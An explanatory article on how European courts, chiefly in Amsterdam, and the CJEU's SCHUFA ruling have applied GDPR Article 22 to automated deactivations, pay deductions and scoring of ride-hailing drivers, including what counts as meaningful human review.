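# What European court cases over automated firing and pay show about contesting AI decisions

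## What rights does European law give a worker who is judged by software?

Companies such as Uber, Ola, Deliveroo and Glovo, known as platforms, sell taxi rides and deliveries through apps and leave much of the daily management of their drivers and couriers to software. The software offers jobs, sets or adjusts pay and flags behaviour that looks suspicious. A flag can lead to deactivation, which means that the platform blocks the worker's account, temporarily or permanently, and the worker can no longer earn through the app. Since 2020, drivers and couriers in Europe have gone to court and to regulators over such decisions. They have relied mainly on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and covers all kinds of personal data. The United Kingdom kept its own version after Brexit.

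A driver might open the app one morning and find a message saying that the company has closed his account because of fraudulent activity. The message does not identify a trip or date, or include any evidence. When he writes back, he gets a standard reply with no name or phone number.

A driver needs four things to contest the closure of his account. He has to know whether software made the decision. He has to understand the decision well enough to identify the mistake, perhaps a faulty GPS trace that made an honest detour look like a padded fare. He has to reach a person who can reopen the account. If that person refuses, he has to be able to appeal to a regulator or a judge. Together these needs make up contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to understand a decision, dispute it and have it changed if it is wrong. The GDPR partly addresses each need, but the relevant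 provisions are scattered across several articles and leave gaps.

### From notice to appeal

Article 13 applies when a company collects data from someone, which for a driver begins at sign-up. The company must disclose whether it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 restricts. If it does, it must also give the driver "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the consequences he should expect. Article 14 extends the duty to data that come from other people, such as a passenger's complaint. Companies tend to meet these duties with a passage in a privacy statement. A driver can learn from it that the platform makes automated decisions about drivers, but not whether the block on his own account was one of them.

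For that he has to ask. Under Article 15 anyone may send a company an access request, and the company must hand over a copy of the person's data along with their purposes, recipients and sources. Article 15(1)(h) adds the same information about automated decisions and their logic that Article 13 promised at the start. The answer is free and has to be intelligible. It is due within a month, but the company may take two more if the request is complex, so a driver with no income can wait a quarter of a year for a reply that is perfectly on time. Recital 63 of the GDPR allows for trade secrets, with the proviso that they should not lead the company to refuse all information. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain its purpose and help courts to interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.)

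If the reply contains a fraud score, the driver can use Article 16, which gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected. European regulators hold that this right covers scores as well as the data that went into them. But it is of limited use against a score that only states a probability. In the regulators' own example, a medical computer system puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and this profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill. By the same reasoning, an honest driver's high fraud score may be statistically correct. He can add a statement to his file, but to undo the block he has to challenge the decision itself under Article 22.

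Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for him or "similarly significantly affects" him. The article expressly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or risk of fraud. Article 22(2) lifts the restriction in three cases:

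- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. A platform that blocks accounts over fraud will most naturally rely on its contract with the driver. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as something that legislation may authorise, but a company's own fraud policy is not legislation.

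Much depends on how strictly one reads words like "solely" and "necessary". The fullest early guidance came from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251, by the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection regulators. The Working Party issued the final version in February 2018, three months before the GDPR took effect. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies, lawyers and judges have relied on them ever since.

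The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition. On that view, the company breaks the law by taking the decision at all, unless an exception applies, and the driver need not object beforehand. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies the software's output, with no real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. To rely on the exception for "necessary" decisions, the company must show that no less intrusive method would work as well, though the Working Party accepted that volume can sometimes justify automation, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post.

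The guidelines list cancelling a contract as a legal effect, and denying someone an employment opportunity as an effect that may be similarly significant. A permanent deactivation fits either description fairly easily, but a slightly lower fare on one trip is harder to classify.

The Working Party also recommended that companies include a link to an appeals process when they deliver an automated decision, with agreed timescales for the review and a named contact. It listed this as good practice, so a company that leaves it out has not broken the law for that reason alone. The binding text requires a way to contest the decision but leaves the design to the company.

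Article 22 applies only if software alone made the decision, a limit that shaped most of the litigation. If a human took a meaningful part, the company owes none of the Article 22(3) safeguards. Its duty to explain the logic may disappear too, because Articles 13 and 15 tie that duty to "automated decision-making, including profiling, referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". They require information about the logic "at least in those cases", and lawyers have argued over whether "at least" extends the duty to other cases. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a 2023 Dutch commentary by Metikoš, cites an Austrian regulator that granted a request for this information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later chose the narrow reading. So a driver may have to prove that no human really decided before he is entitled to the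 information that would help him prove it. Uber won much of the first round in 2021 on the question of human involvement.

The right to go to an outside body has no such condition. Article 77 lets a worker complain to a data protection authority, in particular where he lives or works or where the infringement took place. If the authority has not reported on progress within three months, he can take it to court. Article 79 lets him sue the company directly, and Article 82 provides for compensation. Article 80 lets him mandate a non-profit organisation to act for him, which matters to someone who has just lost his income. But what a judge can order on the substance of his case depends on which of the earlier rights he holds.

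These provisions remain the law in the EU. The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. EU legislators are also working on amendments to the GDPR. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position, and negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come.

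### The quarrel over a right to explanation

Recital 71 lists more safeguards for automated decisions than Article 22(3) does. It adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, researchers and journalists widely reported that Europe had created a right to have algorithms explained.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR had not created such a right. They first distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining a specific decision. An explanation of the system covers which kinds of data it uses, what its decision tree looks like and what follows from its output. An explanation of a decision covers which data counted in this person's case and how much weight each item carried. Our driver would learn from the first that the platform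 checks location data and cancellation patterns for signs of fraud, and from the second that it blocked him over eleven cancelled trips in the first week of March. Before a decision exists, a company can explain only the system, because there are not yet any reasons for the particular case.

Wachter and colleagues then examined each possible legal basis for a right to have a decision explained. The notice duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply before the decision, so they can only cover how the system works in general. Recital 71 mentions explanation but is not binding, and the binding Article 22(3) does not mention it. An earlier draft of the law had included the right, so its omission from the final text looked intentional to them. A person can use the right of access in Article 15 after a decision, but they concluded from how courts and governments had applied its predecessor, a 1995 directive,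 that it too covered only a system's general functioning. In their view, the GDPR therefore granted only a limited "right to be informed". They added that even if recital 71 were binding, it would help only people whose case met all the conditions of Article 22(1).

Other scholars, among whom Metikoš names Claudio Sarra and Emre Bayamlıoğlu, derive a right to explanation from the right to contest. They argue that a person cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds, so a law that guarantees the right to contest must also guarantee enough explanation to use it. This answers the objection about recital 71, because the right to contest is in the binding text of Article 22(3). The drafting history still counts against the argument, which also leaves open how much explanation is enough. A driver can hardly rebut an accusation of fraud without knowing which trips the company suspects,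 whereas someone disputing a credit score may be able to make much of their case with a list of the factors and their rough weights.

Both sides could cite the regulators' guidelines. In one passage the Working Party wrote that the information must be comprehensive enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision, and in another that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how the company reached it and on what basis. But it also wrote that Article 15(1)(h) requires the company to give general information, notably the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", rather than explain a particular decision. A driver probably could not learn from aggregate weights why he lost his account.

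No higher court had settled the matter when the drivers sued. The EU's Court of Justice first considered Article 22 in a dispute over Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) dates this to March 2023. The Amsterdam judges who received the drivers' claims in 2020 had to rely on the article's text, the guidelines and scholarship that was divided. The 2023 appeal ruling was closer to the view of the scholars who wanted a real explanation.

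### Why British drivers sued in Amsterdam

The first claimants were drivers in the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *UK-based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings to obtain Uber's algorithm* (2020), they filed their case at the Amsterdam district court on 21 July 2020 because Uber has its European headquarters in that city. Article 79(2) lets claimants sue either in a country where the company has an establishment or in the country where they live, and the drivers chose the first option. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit led by the former Uber driver James Farrar, organised most of the Amsterdam cases that followed. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam over automated pay and the allocation of rides.

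Drivers who had lost their livelihood turned to privacy law. Employment law is the usual way to challenge a dismissal or a pay cut, but much of its protection depends on an employment status that the platforms deny their drivers have. Uber argued that it ran a technology platform and that its drivers were independent contractors. The GDPR protects any natural person whose data a company processes, so a self-employed driver can send an access request on the same terms as an employee.

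Workers could also use the data as evidence in disputes over their employment status. On the day the Amsterdam case began, the UK Supreme Court was hearing Uber's appeal against a ruling that its drivers were "workers", entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber lost that appeal in February 2021. The law firm Clifford Chance reported that the Amsterdam claimants wanted to use information about the algorithm to show that Uber acted as their employer. A person who makes an access request need not give a purpose, and British litigants had long used such requests to look for evidence before a lawsuit. But the firm warned that even with meaningful information, workers might be unable to isolate the process that put them at a disadvantage.

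In September 2021 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber's drivers were employees under the collective agreement for taxi transport. The trade union FNV had brought the case, and a central question was how far software can do the job of a boss. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status* (2021) lists among the court's reasons Uber's use of algorithmic management, in which the court saw a "modern relationship of authority".

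On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and refused to declare all Dutch Uber drivers employees. It held that the drivers who had joined the appeal on Uber's side, six according to Allwork.Space's *Dutch Court Rejects Employee Status For Uber Drivers* (2026), were self-employed. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) gives the grounds: the drivers had invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could turn down rides and bore financial risk, and many drivers worked for several platforms at once. The court followed guidance from the Dutch Supreme Court, which had held in February 2025 that no single factor takes precedence and that two drivers doing identical work may have different legal status. Other Uber drivers could therefore still qualify as employees. FNV was considering a further appeal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees,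 appeal court rules* (2026).

This makes data rights more important for a Dutch driver whose account has been blocked. He cannot count on an employee's protection against dismissal unless he first proves that he himself is an employee, using facts such as how freely he could refuse rides and what happened when he did. Uber's records contain much of this evidence, and an access request is one of the few ways he can get it.

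## What did the drivers ask for, and why did they mostly lose in 2021?

Several drivers had sent Uber and Ola access requests before they went to court. The companies replied with a few digital files, which the drivers considered incomplete. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam district court decided three cases. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for fraud. The other two, one against Uber and one against Ola, were about access to data. The drivers won some data from both companies. But of the systems they complained about, the court treated only Ola's automatic deductions from earnings as a solely automated decision of the kind that Article 22 restricts.

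### The software in dispute

Uber's software matched passengers with drivers, set the price of each ride and calculated drivers' average ratings. It also flagged possible fraud to a group of employees called the Operational Risk team, and it could temporarily block a driver's account without waiting for them. According to Uber, the team then investigated by hand. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a labour-law foundation's summary of the deactivation ruling, adds that Uber permanently closed an account only if two members of the team agreed.

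Ola, whose parent company is in Bangalore, offered a similar app. Its fraud probability score used a driver's data to predict how reliable he was. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022), a survey of European case law, reports that Ola quietly stopped offering rides to some drivers it suspected. An earnings profile affected bonuses and the allocation of work. A system called Guardian alerted staff to irregularities that might point to a safety problem, and someone then checked by phone. Another system decided whether a ride was valid and, if it was not, took a penalty or deduction out of the driver's earnings.

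### Four deactivated drivers

The four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, filed their case on 26 October 2020 (The Next Web, 2020). Uber had told each of them in a message that it had deactivated their account over fraudulent activity and that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the breach, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. They also asked for the data behind the accusations and for information about the logic behind the decisions.

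Uber argued from the start that people had made the decisions. When the drivers filed their case, it told the BBC that its specialist team had manually reviewed each decision. In court it said that the software only flags potential fraud and that the Operational Risk team decides whether to end the contract.

The court accepted this account without having to test it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that under Dutch civil procedure, a statement by one party counts as proven if the other party does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of how its team worked. They probably could not have contested it in any detail, because Uber had not heard them before it decided and they had seen only the result of its procedure.

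Once the court accepted that humans had made the decisions, Article 22 no longer applied, and the drivers lost their claim to information about the logic behind them. Gellert and colleagues thought this was clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions. Two years later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that Uber had not shown that its human review was more than symbolic.

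The court did order Uber to give two of the drivers access to the data it had used, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. The right to a copy of one's personal data does not depend on Article 22, so Uber could have to give a driver the data behind an accusation even if a human had made the accusation.

Uber could not defend the temporary blocks by pointing to human review, because its software imposed them automatically. It won on this complaint because Article 22 also requires a decision to have legal or similarly significant effects, and the court held that a temporary block over suspected fraud did not. According to Hiessl, the court relied on the Working Party's guidelines, which mention "a prolonged or permanent impact", and on the examples in recital 71, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

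This was a narrow reading of the guidelines, which list prolonged impact as one of several possibilities. Another is that the decision could significantly affect a person's "circumstances, behaviour or choices". A driver who pays for his car by the week and cannot log in for several days could reasonably say that a block had affected his circumstances. In 2023 the Court of Appeal applied the same guidelines and found that temporary blocks met the threshold. The Dutch data protection authority also objected to the blocks when it fined Uber nearly €825 million in 2026, a decision that the French regulator CNIL describes in *Automated decisions*.

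### Uber's data, and the charge of abuse

In the second Uber case, the drivers wanted to see how the company managed them from day to day. They asked for their personal data and an explanation of the automated systems behind their work, partly to show that Uber controlled them as an employer would. The court found some of these requests too broad. Recital 63 lets a company that holds a large amount of data about someone ask which information they want. Hiessl reports that the court relied on this to hold that the companies need not answer a demand for all personal data or for very loosely defined categories of it.

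The court said that the drivers had not adequately explained why ride matching or pricing had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Appeal later reversed both findings. In 2021 the drivers' main gain against Uber in this case was access to the ratings for individual trips, in a form that would not identify passengers, as the App Drivers & Couriers Union announced in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

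Uber told the press the court had confirmed that its dispatch system "does not equate to automated decision-making". That went further than the reasoning Gellert and colleagues describe. The court had found that the drivers failed to show a significant effect, but it had not found that a human matched them with passengers.

The companies argued that the drivers were abusing their data rights by using them for collective bargaining. This argument could have ended both access cases, but the court rejected it. In the case against Ola, the drivers told the court that they needed the data to calculate the wages due to them, to organise and to build bargaining power. The UK Supreme Court's ruling against Uber the month before had given drivers a reason to count the hours they were logged on to an app.

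According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers*, the court in the Ola case held that people who request their data need not give a reason or show a particular interest, and that a company alleging abuse must prove it. The drivers had said that they wanted to check whether their data were accurate and whether the company processed them lawfully. The court found this sufficient, even though the drivers and their union also wanted evidence for lawsuits about employment status.

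Ola tried a similar argument against the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR, which lets people take their data to another service. The court agreed that an important aim of this right is to stop companies locking in their customers, but it saw no reason why drivers could not also use it to analyse their own records. It still refused to order Ola to supply the data in the spreadsheet format the drivers wanted.

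The ruling on abuse mattered beyond the two access cases because, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, it laid the ground for a union-controlled data trust in which drivers would pool the data they obtained. One driver's file may show that his pay fell in March, but he needs to compare it with other drivers' files to find out whether the company changed its formula or he had a bad month.

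### Why Ola's deductions were different

Three drivers brought the case against Ola and asked the court to impose a penalty of €2,000 for each day the company failed to comply. The court turned down several of their requests, including those for GPS data and for the history of accepted and cancelled bookings, because the drivers had not shown clearly enough that they couldn't already access this data through the Ola app. The court then considered each of Ola's automated systems separately. The results below come from Hiessl and from WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the judgment.

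| Ola system | Did Ola have to disclose the personal data it used? | Did the court treat it as an Article 22 decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud probability score | Yes | No |
| Earnings profile | Yes | No |
| Guardian | Yes | No |
| Penalties and deductions | Yes | Yes |
| Matching of drivers and passengers | No | No |

The court regarded the fraud probability score as profiling because Ola used it to predict drivers' behaviour and reliability. Ola therefore had to show drivers the data that went into their profiles and the segments it had placed them in. A driver could use this to find a wrong entry, but not to learn how much that entry counted towards his score. The weighting is part of the logic, which the court required Ola to explain only for Article 22 decisions.

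Ola's deductions met both conditions of Article 22. Ola's own explanation showed that no human intervened before the system declared a ride invalid and took the money. The court also found the effect significant, because a deduction changed what a driver could claim under his contract. Ola had not argued that any exception in Article 22(2) applied, and the judges saw none in the file.

The court therefore ordered Ola to tell the drivers, within two months, "the main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision", so they could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. They added that Ola would probably also have to let drivers ask a human to reconsider a deduction.

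By these standards, a driver had stronger rights over a deduction from one fare than over a block that stopped him from earning any fares. This distinction fits badly with the purpose of Article 22, since a block can easily cost a driver more. One defence of it is that a deduction directly changes a sum the company owes.

The court relied on each company's own account to decide whether humans were involved in its decisions. Uber won on this point after describing a team of reviewers, which the drivers did not contradict. Ola lost after describing a process with no human in it, so a company that reads both judgments has little reason to be as candid.

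### Who has to prove that a machine decided?

The App Drivers & Couriers Union objected that the court had "unduly put the burden of proof on workers", according to a press release quoted by DP Tribune. Drivers had to show that they had been subject to automated decision-making before they could demand information about it, but only Uber had the evidence of who had opened a driver's file, what that person had looked at and how often the team overruled the software. The union also objected that drivers had to specify their requests, because a driver who does not know what a company records can hardly name it.

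The court was following the ordinary rule in Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure. A party who relies on certain facts must prove them, unless a special rule or reasonableness and fairness require the burden of proof to be divided differently. The GDPR arguably contains such a special rule, because Articles 5(2) and 24 require a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation.

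The Dutch law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne contrasts these provisions in his course slides, *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG* (Zwenne, 2023). He cites a March 2023 ruling against Facebook, in which the same Amsterdam district court required Facebook's Irish subsidiary to prove that it had properly informed its users. The judges pointed out that the relevant facts lay mainly within the subsidiary's own domain.

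The same could be said of Uber and its risk team. However, Facebook clearly had a duty to inform its users, and the dispute was over whether it had done so. Uber had to explain its logic only if the decision was solely automated, so it could reply that it had no compliance to demonstrate until someone established that the decision was.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal eased the drivers' burden of proof without reversing it. Hiessl explains that the absence of meaningful human involvement could count as proven if the drivers made a credible initial case and Uber failed to rebut it to a heightened standard. The drivers did not need to know how Uber's risk team worked. They could point out that nobody had heard them before the decision, and Uber then had to give specifics about its review. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court had no concrete examples or figures showing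 that the team had talked to blocked drivers before deciding.

Zwenne's slides describe one of the appeal rulings as a partial reversal of the burden of proof, but add a question mark. That doubt seems justified, because the court relied on Dutch procedural law, which judges in other countries need not follow. The court also kept the rule that a company has to explain its logic only if Article 22 applies, so drivers must still first point to such a decision. That is feasible for someone with a dated deactivation message, but much harder for a driver who merely suspects that the app has been offering him fewer rides, since he may be unable to identify any decision.

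### The default judgment

Another judgment, made public in April 2021, seemed to contradict the March ruling on deactivations. The Amsterdam district court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, five British and one Dutch, because the company had dismissed them by solely automated means. These were not the four drivers from the March case, although UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) conflated the two cases. The court annulled Uber's decisions and gave it a week to reopen the accounts, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. Computer Weekly reported total compensation of just under €99,000.

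The court had issued this judgment on 24 February, about two weeks before the March rulings, and had done so by default because the defendant did not appear. In a default case, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded, without weighing evidence from both sides. The wording fits this procedure, since the court annulled decisions about alleged breaches of Uber's terms "and/or" alleged fraud "and/or" the end of the contract, without working out which of these applied to which driver.

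A default judgment binds the parties but gives other judges little guidance. The court made no finding about how Uber's review worked, because nobody had described it. Hiessl compares the drivers' success to a scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches an unprepared chess player. In the March case, Uber did defend itself, and the same court accepted its account.

The two sides disagreed about why Uber had stayed away. Uber said it first heard of the case in April, when the union began briefing the media. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that he had warned the company before he sued and that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at its Amsterdam headquarters. *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021), in the trade publication TaxiPoint, reported that Uber would apply to have the judgment set aside, arguing that nobody had handed it to a board member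 in person. The App Drivers & Couriers Union's victory announcement, *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, said that the deadline had passed and Uber had neither reinstated the drivers nor paid them. The outcome of Uber's application does not seem to be public.

One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla of London, also won a case in England. Uber's app had detected two attempts to sign in to his account from different places, and Uber accused him of sharing it. A month later Transport for London revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for the rival apps Kapten and Bolt either. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), he described losing all his minicab work and feeling helpless, "in a dark place". On 12 April 2021 the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered Transport for London to give him his licence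 back. The court criticised its willingness to accept Uber's evidence and concluded that "no investigation has taken place".

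## When does a human reviewer count?

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reconsidered the case of the four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for fraud (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). Uber again argued that people had made the decisions. The district court had accepted this argument in 2021, but three of the drivers won on appeal. The judges treated their deactivations as solely automated because Uber had not shown that its reviewers contributed anything substantial. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview first.

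### Three drivers won and one lost

Uber said that software called ERAF checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules, and that two members of its Operational Risk team in Kraków, Poland, then made the final decision. The software might flag a driver who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time, which Uber regarded as a possible sign of "cancellation fraud". According to BDK Advokati, internal protocols required the two employees to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's findings before they confirmed fraud or ruled it out.

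The court held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", even though the process as described included a second reviewer and an instruction to look beyond the flag.

The judges started from Uber's privacy statement, which was written to satisfy Article 13. As Biber recounts, Uber told users in it that it made an automated decision when it deactivated people it had identified as fraudsters, and this became evidence against the company. The court also classed the fraud detection as profiling and noted that Uber's messages to the drivers were vague.

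The effect on the drivers was easy to establish. Uber had ended their contracts, which is a legal effect, and had cut off the income they hoped to use to recover their investments. The court added that an accusation of fraud could damage a driver's later work, for instance by affecting his taxi licence. Uber had warned in an email of 4 August 2020 that it might notify the police. These passages appear in translation in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from the winning side. The worry about licences was realistic, since Transport for London had revoked Abdifatah Abdalla's.

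That left the human review. BDK Advokati, WageIndicator and Worker Info Exchange between them report four gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not show that anyone had contacted the three drivers, or let them give their side, before it closed their accounts.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver and then decided, on the basis of that conversation, whether to make the block permanent.
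- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.
- Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome.

Uber probably hurt its case most by giving no examples of flagged drivers whom its reviewers had cleared. A team that really investigates will sometimes find that the software was wrong. Even a few such examples, with dates and reasons, would have shown that a flag did not decide the outcome, and only Uber could have provided them.

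The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków team's work mattered, not that the team had never opened the drivers' files. Eurofound (2023) slightly overstates the ruling by summarising it as a finding that the reviews "are only a symbolic act". With better records, Uber or another platform could successfully defend the same two-person procedure.

Biber also lists the team's location among the court's considerations. Location is weak evidence by itself, because an employee in Kraków with the full trip records can judge a pattern of cancellations as well as a manager in London. It matters more if the employee also never speaks to the driver and works only from data the software has already processed, so that she has little chance of learning anything the software missed.

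One driver's case was different because Uber said it had held a personal interview before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. This driver had also received a message describing the behaviour in question, but the other three had not.

Because of the interview, this driver also had no right to information about the software's logic, since the court tied that right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial supporting role even when a human takes the final decision, and the person affected then has just as much interest in knowing how the algorithm works. The ruling gives platforms a good reason to talk to drivers before dismissing them, but it also means that a single conversation can let platforms avoid explaining the system that singled the driver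 out.

### What a reviewer needs

The regulators' 2017 guidelines already required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam rulings require a company to back this with evidence. In the parallel case against Ola, the Court of Appeal wrote that oversight must be "meaningful and not merely symbolic". According to *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, the court added that the company must record how much humans intervene and at what stage. This record belongs in the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

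Suppose the software flags a driver for cancelling eleven trips in a week. A reviewer who sees only that number can't tell why he cancelled. If she can also read his messages with passengers, she may learn that several of them were waiting with small children and that he had no child seat. She needs to know enough about the work to recognise this as a good reason to cancel. She also needs the power to clear him without first persuading a supervisor who has a target for closing fraudulent accounts.

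Even a reviewer with all this may treat the review as a formality. For her review to count, there has to be a real chance that she will depart from the software's recommendation. It is hard to tell from a single case whether that chance exists, since careful and careless reviewers alike will close the account of an obvious fraudster. It becomes clearer over many cases, which is why the Amsterdam judges looked for examples and figures.

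A company's internal protocols can help or hurt its claim of human review. Uber required employees to analyse other facts, which suggested real review. A rule that a certain combination of flags always leads to deactivation would suggest the opposite, because the employee would be carrying out a decision the company had already built into its software and manual.

It is less clear whether a company must hear the driver before it decides. BDK Advokati concludes from the ruling that people must have a real opportunity to express their view beforehand. This is sound advice but may overstate the law, because Article 22(3) guarantees a chance to express a point of view but does not specify when, and it applies only once a decision counts as solely automated. The court used the lack of contact as evidence that the review had been symbolic. A company could in principle prove by other means that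 its reviewers influenced the decision, for example with written reasons that discuss facts the software had not used. This would often be difficult when the accusation is fraud, since the driver may be the only person who knows why he took a detour.

In July 2025, after a public consultation that spring, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published guidance on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. The guidance considers the reviewer together with the technology and its design, the work process and the company's governance. When the AP opened the consultation, it warned that time pressure or an unclear interface could affect the outcome of a decision. The Amsterdam test concentrates on who the reviewer is and what she did, and the guidance adds the conditions she works under. A qualified employee with full authority may still approve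 nearly everything if her screen opens on the word "fraud" and she has to click through four menus to reach the trip records.

Courts have sometimes required more human involvement than Article 22 does. In 2019 the administrative court of Lazio, the region around Rome, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned thousands of Italian teachers to the wrong posts. Biber quotes the court's view that automation may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in an administrative procedure. The court applied principles of public law, which do not govern a taxi app. Article 22 lets a platform automate everything up to the final decision, as long as a human really makes that decision.

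*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) questions whether Article 22 is the right tool for this, contrasting it with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. On this view, the test under Article 22 is whether a human took part in the decision, so a company can be tempted to add someone who approves whatever the software produces. A supervisor who monitors a running system and can step in may protect people better than an employee who signs off each case. This is a fair criticism of Article 22's wording, but it applies less well to the Amsterdam ruling, where Uber lost even though two humans were involved.

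### When the score is itself the decision

Eight months after the Uber ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the software's output could be a decision before any human saw it.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a person identified as OQ who was refused a loan after the credit agency Schufa supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked Schufa what data it held. Schufa disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor. It also argued that it only passed on information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse took no further action against Schufa, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021.

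If Schufa was right, OQ could not get an explanation from either the bank or Schufa. The bank made the decision but could not explain the score, because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it. Schufa knew, but did not have to tell OQ because it had not made the decision. The two companies could therefore divide the process so that neither had to provide the information Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to.

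Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court on the case, had proposed in March 2023 that the score itself could count as the "decision". According to Biber, he reasoned that granting credit involves several stages, including profiling, the score calculation and the bank's final answer. If the score largely predetermines that answer, the bank's own step is a formality, and the applicant already feels the effect when Schufa calculates the score. A bad score may also restrict and stigmatise a person by itself.

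On 7 December 2023 the CJEU agreed. It read "decision" broadly and warned that a narrow reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (Scoring)* (2024) reproduces the operative part of the judgment. Under that ruling, automatically scoring someone's ability to pay from their personal data is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person.

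The CJEU did not define "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Advocate General had proposed also requiring the bank to follow the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The CJEU left these words out of its answer, so a person may be able to show that a bank relied heavily on the score in one particular case. In practice, though, a pattern of refusals will usually be the best evidence.

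Like a credit score, a fraud flag is an automatic judgement about a person's reliability. Someone else then uses the flag to decide whether to end that person's contract. If the Kraków team closed nearly every account that the software flagged, a driver could argue that the flag was the actual decision because the team's approval was a formality.

Uber's situation also differs from Schufa's. Schufa and the bank were separate companies, but Uber runs both the software and the risk team. Uber can therefore explain its own system, so the gap that worried the CJEU does not arise in quite the same form. An Uber risk analyst can also form her own view by checking the trip records to see whether the alleged fraud took place, whereas a bank employee cannot recalculate a Schufa score.

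The Amsterdam court had already shown in the Ola case that the argument can work within a single company. Ola argued that the court should ask whether the company took automated decisions "on the basis of" its fraud probability score. According to *Data Laws at Work*, the court asked whether Ola's software had produced the score without human involvement, because the score itself significantly affected the driver. This reversed the district court's 2021 finding. The CJEU's later reasoning supports that reversal, although it concerned credit agencies and did not mention ride-hailing.

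The SCHUFA ruling makes it less useful for a platform to add a human reviewer at the end of the process. If the reviewer follows the score closely, the score is still a solely automated decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) draws the same conclusion about human oversight under the AI Act. The Act requires measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But a company that complies may still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because compliance does not show how heavily its staff rely on the output.

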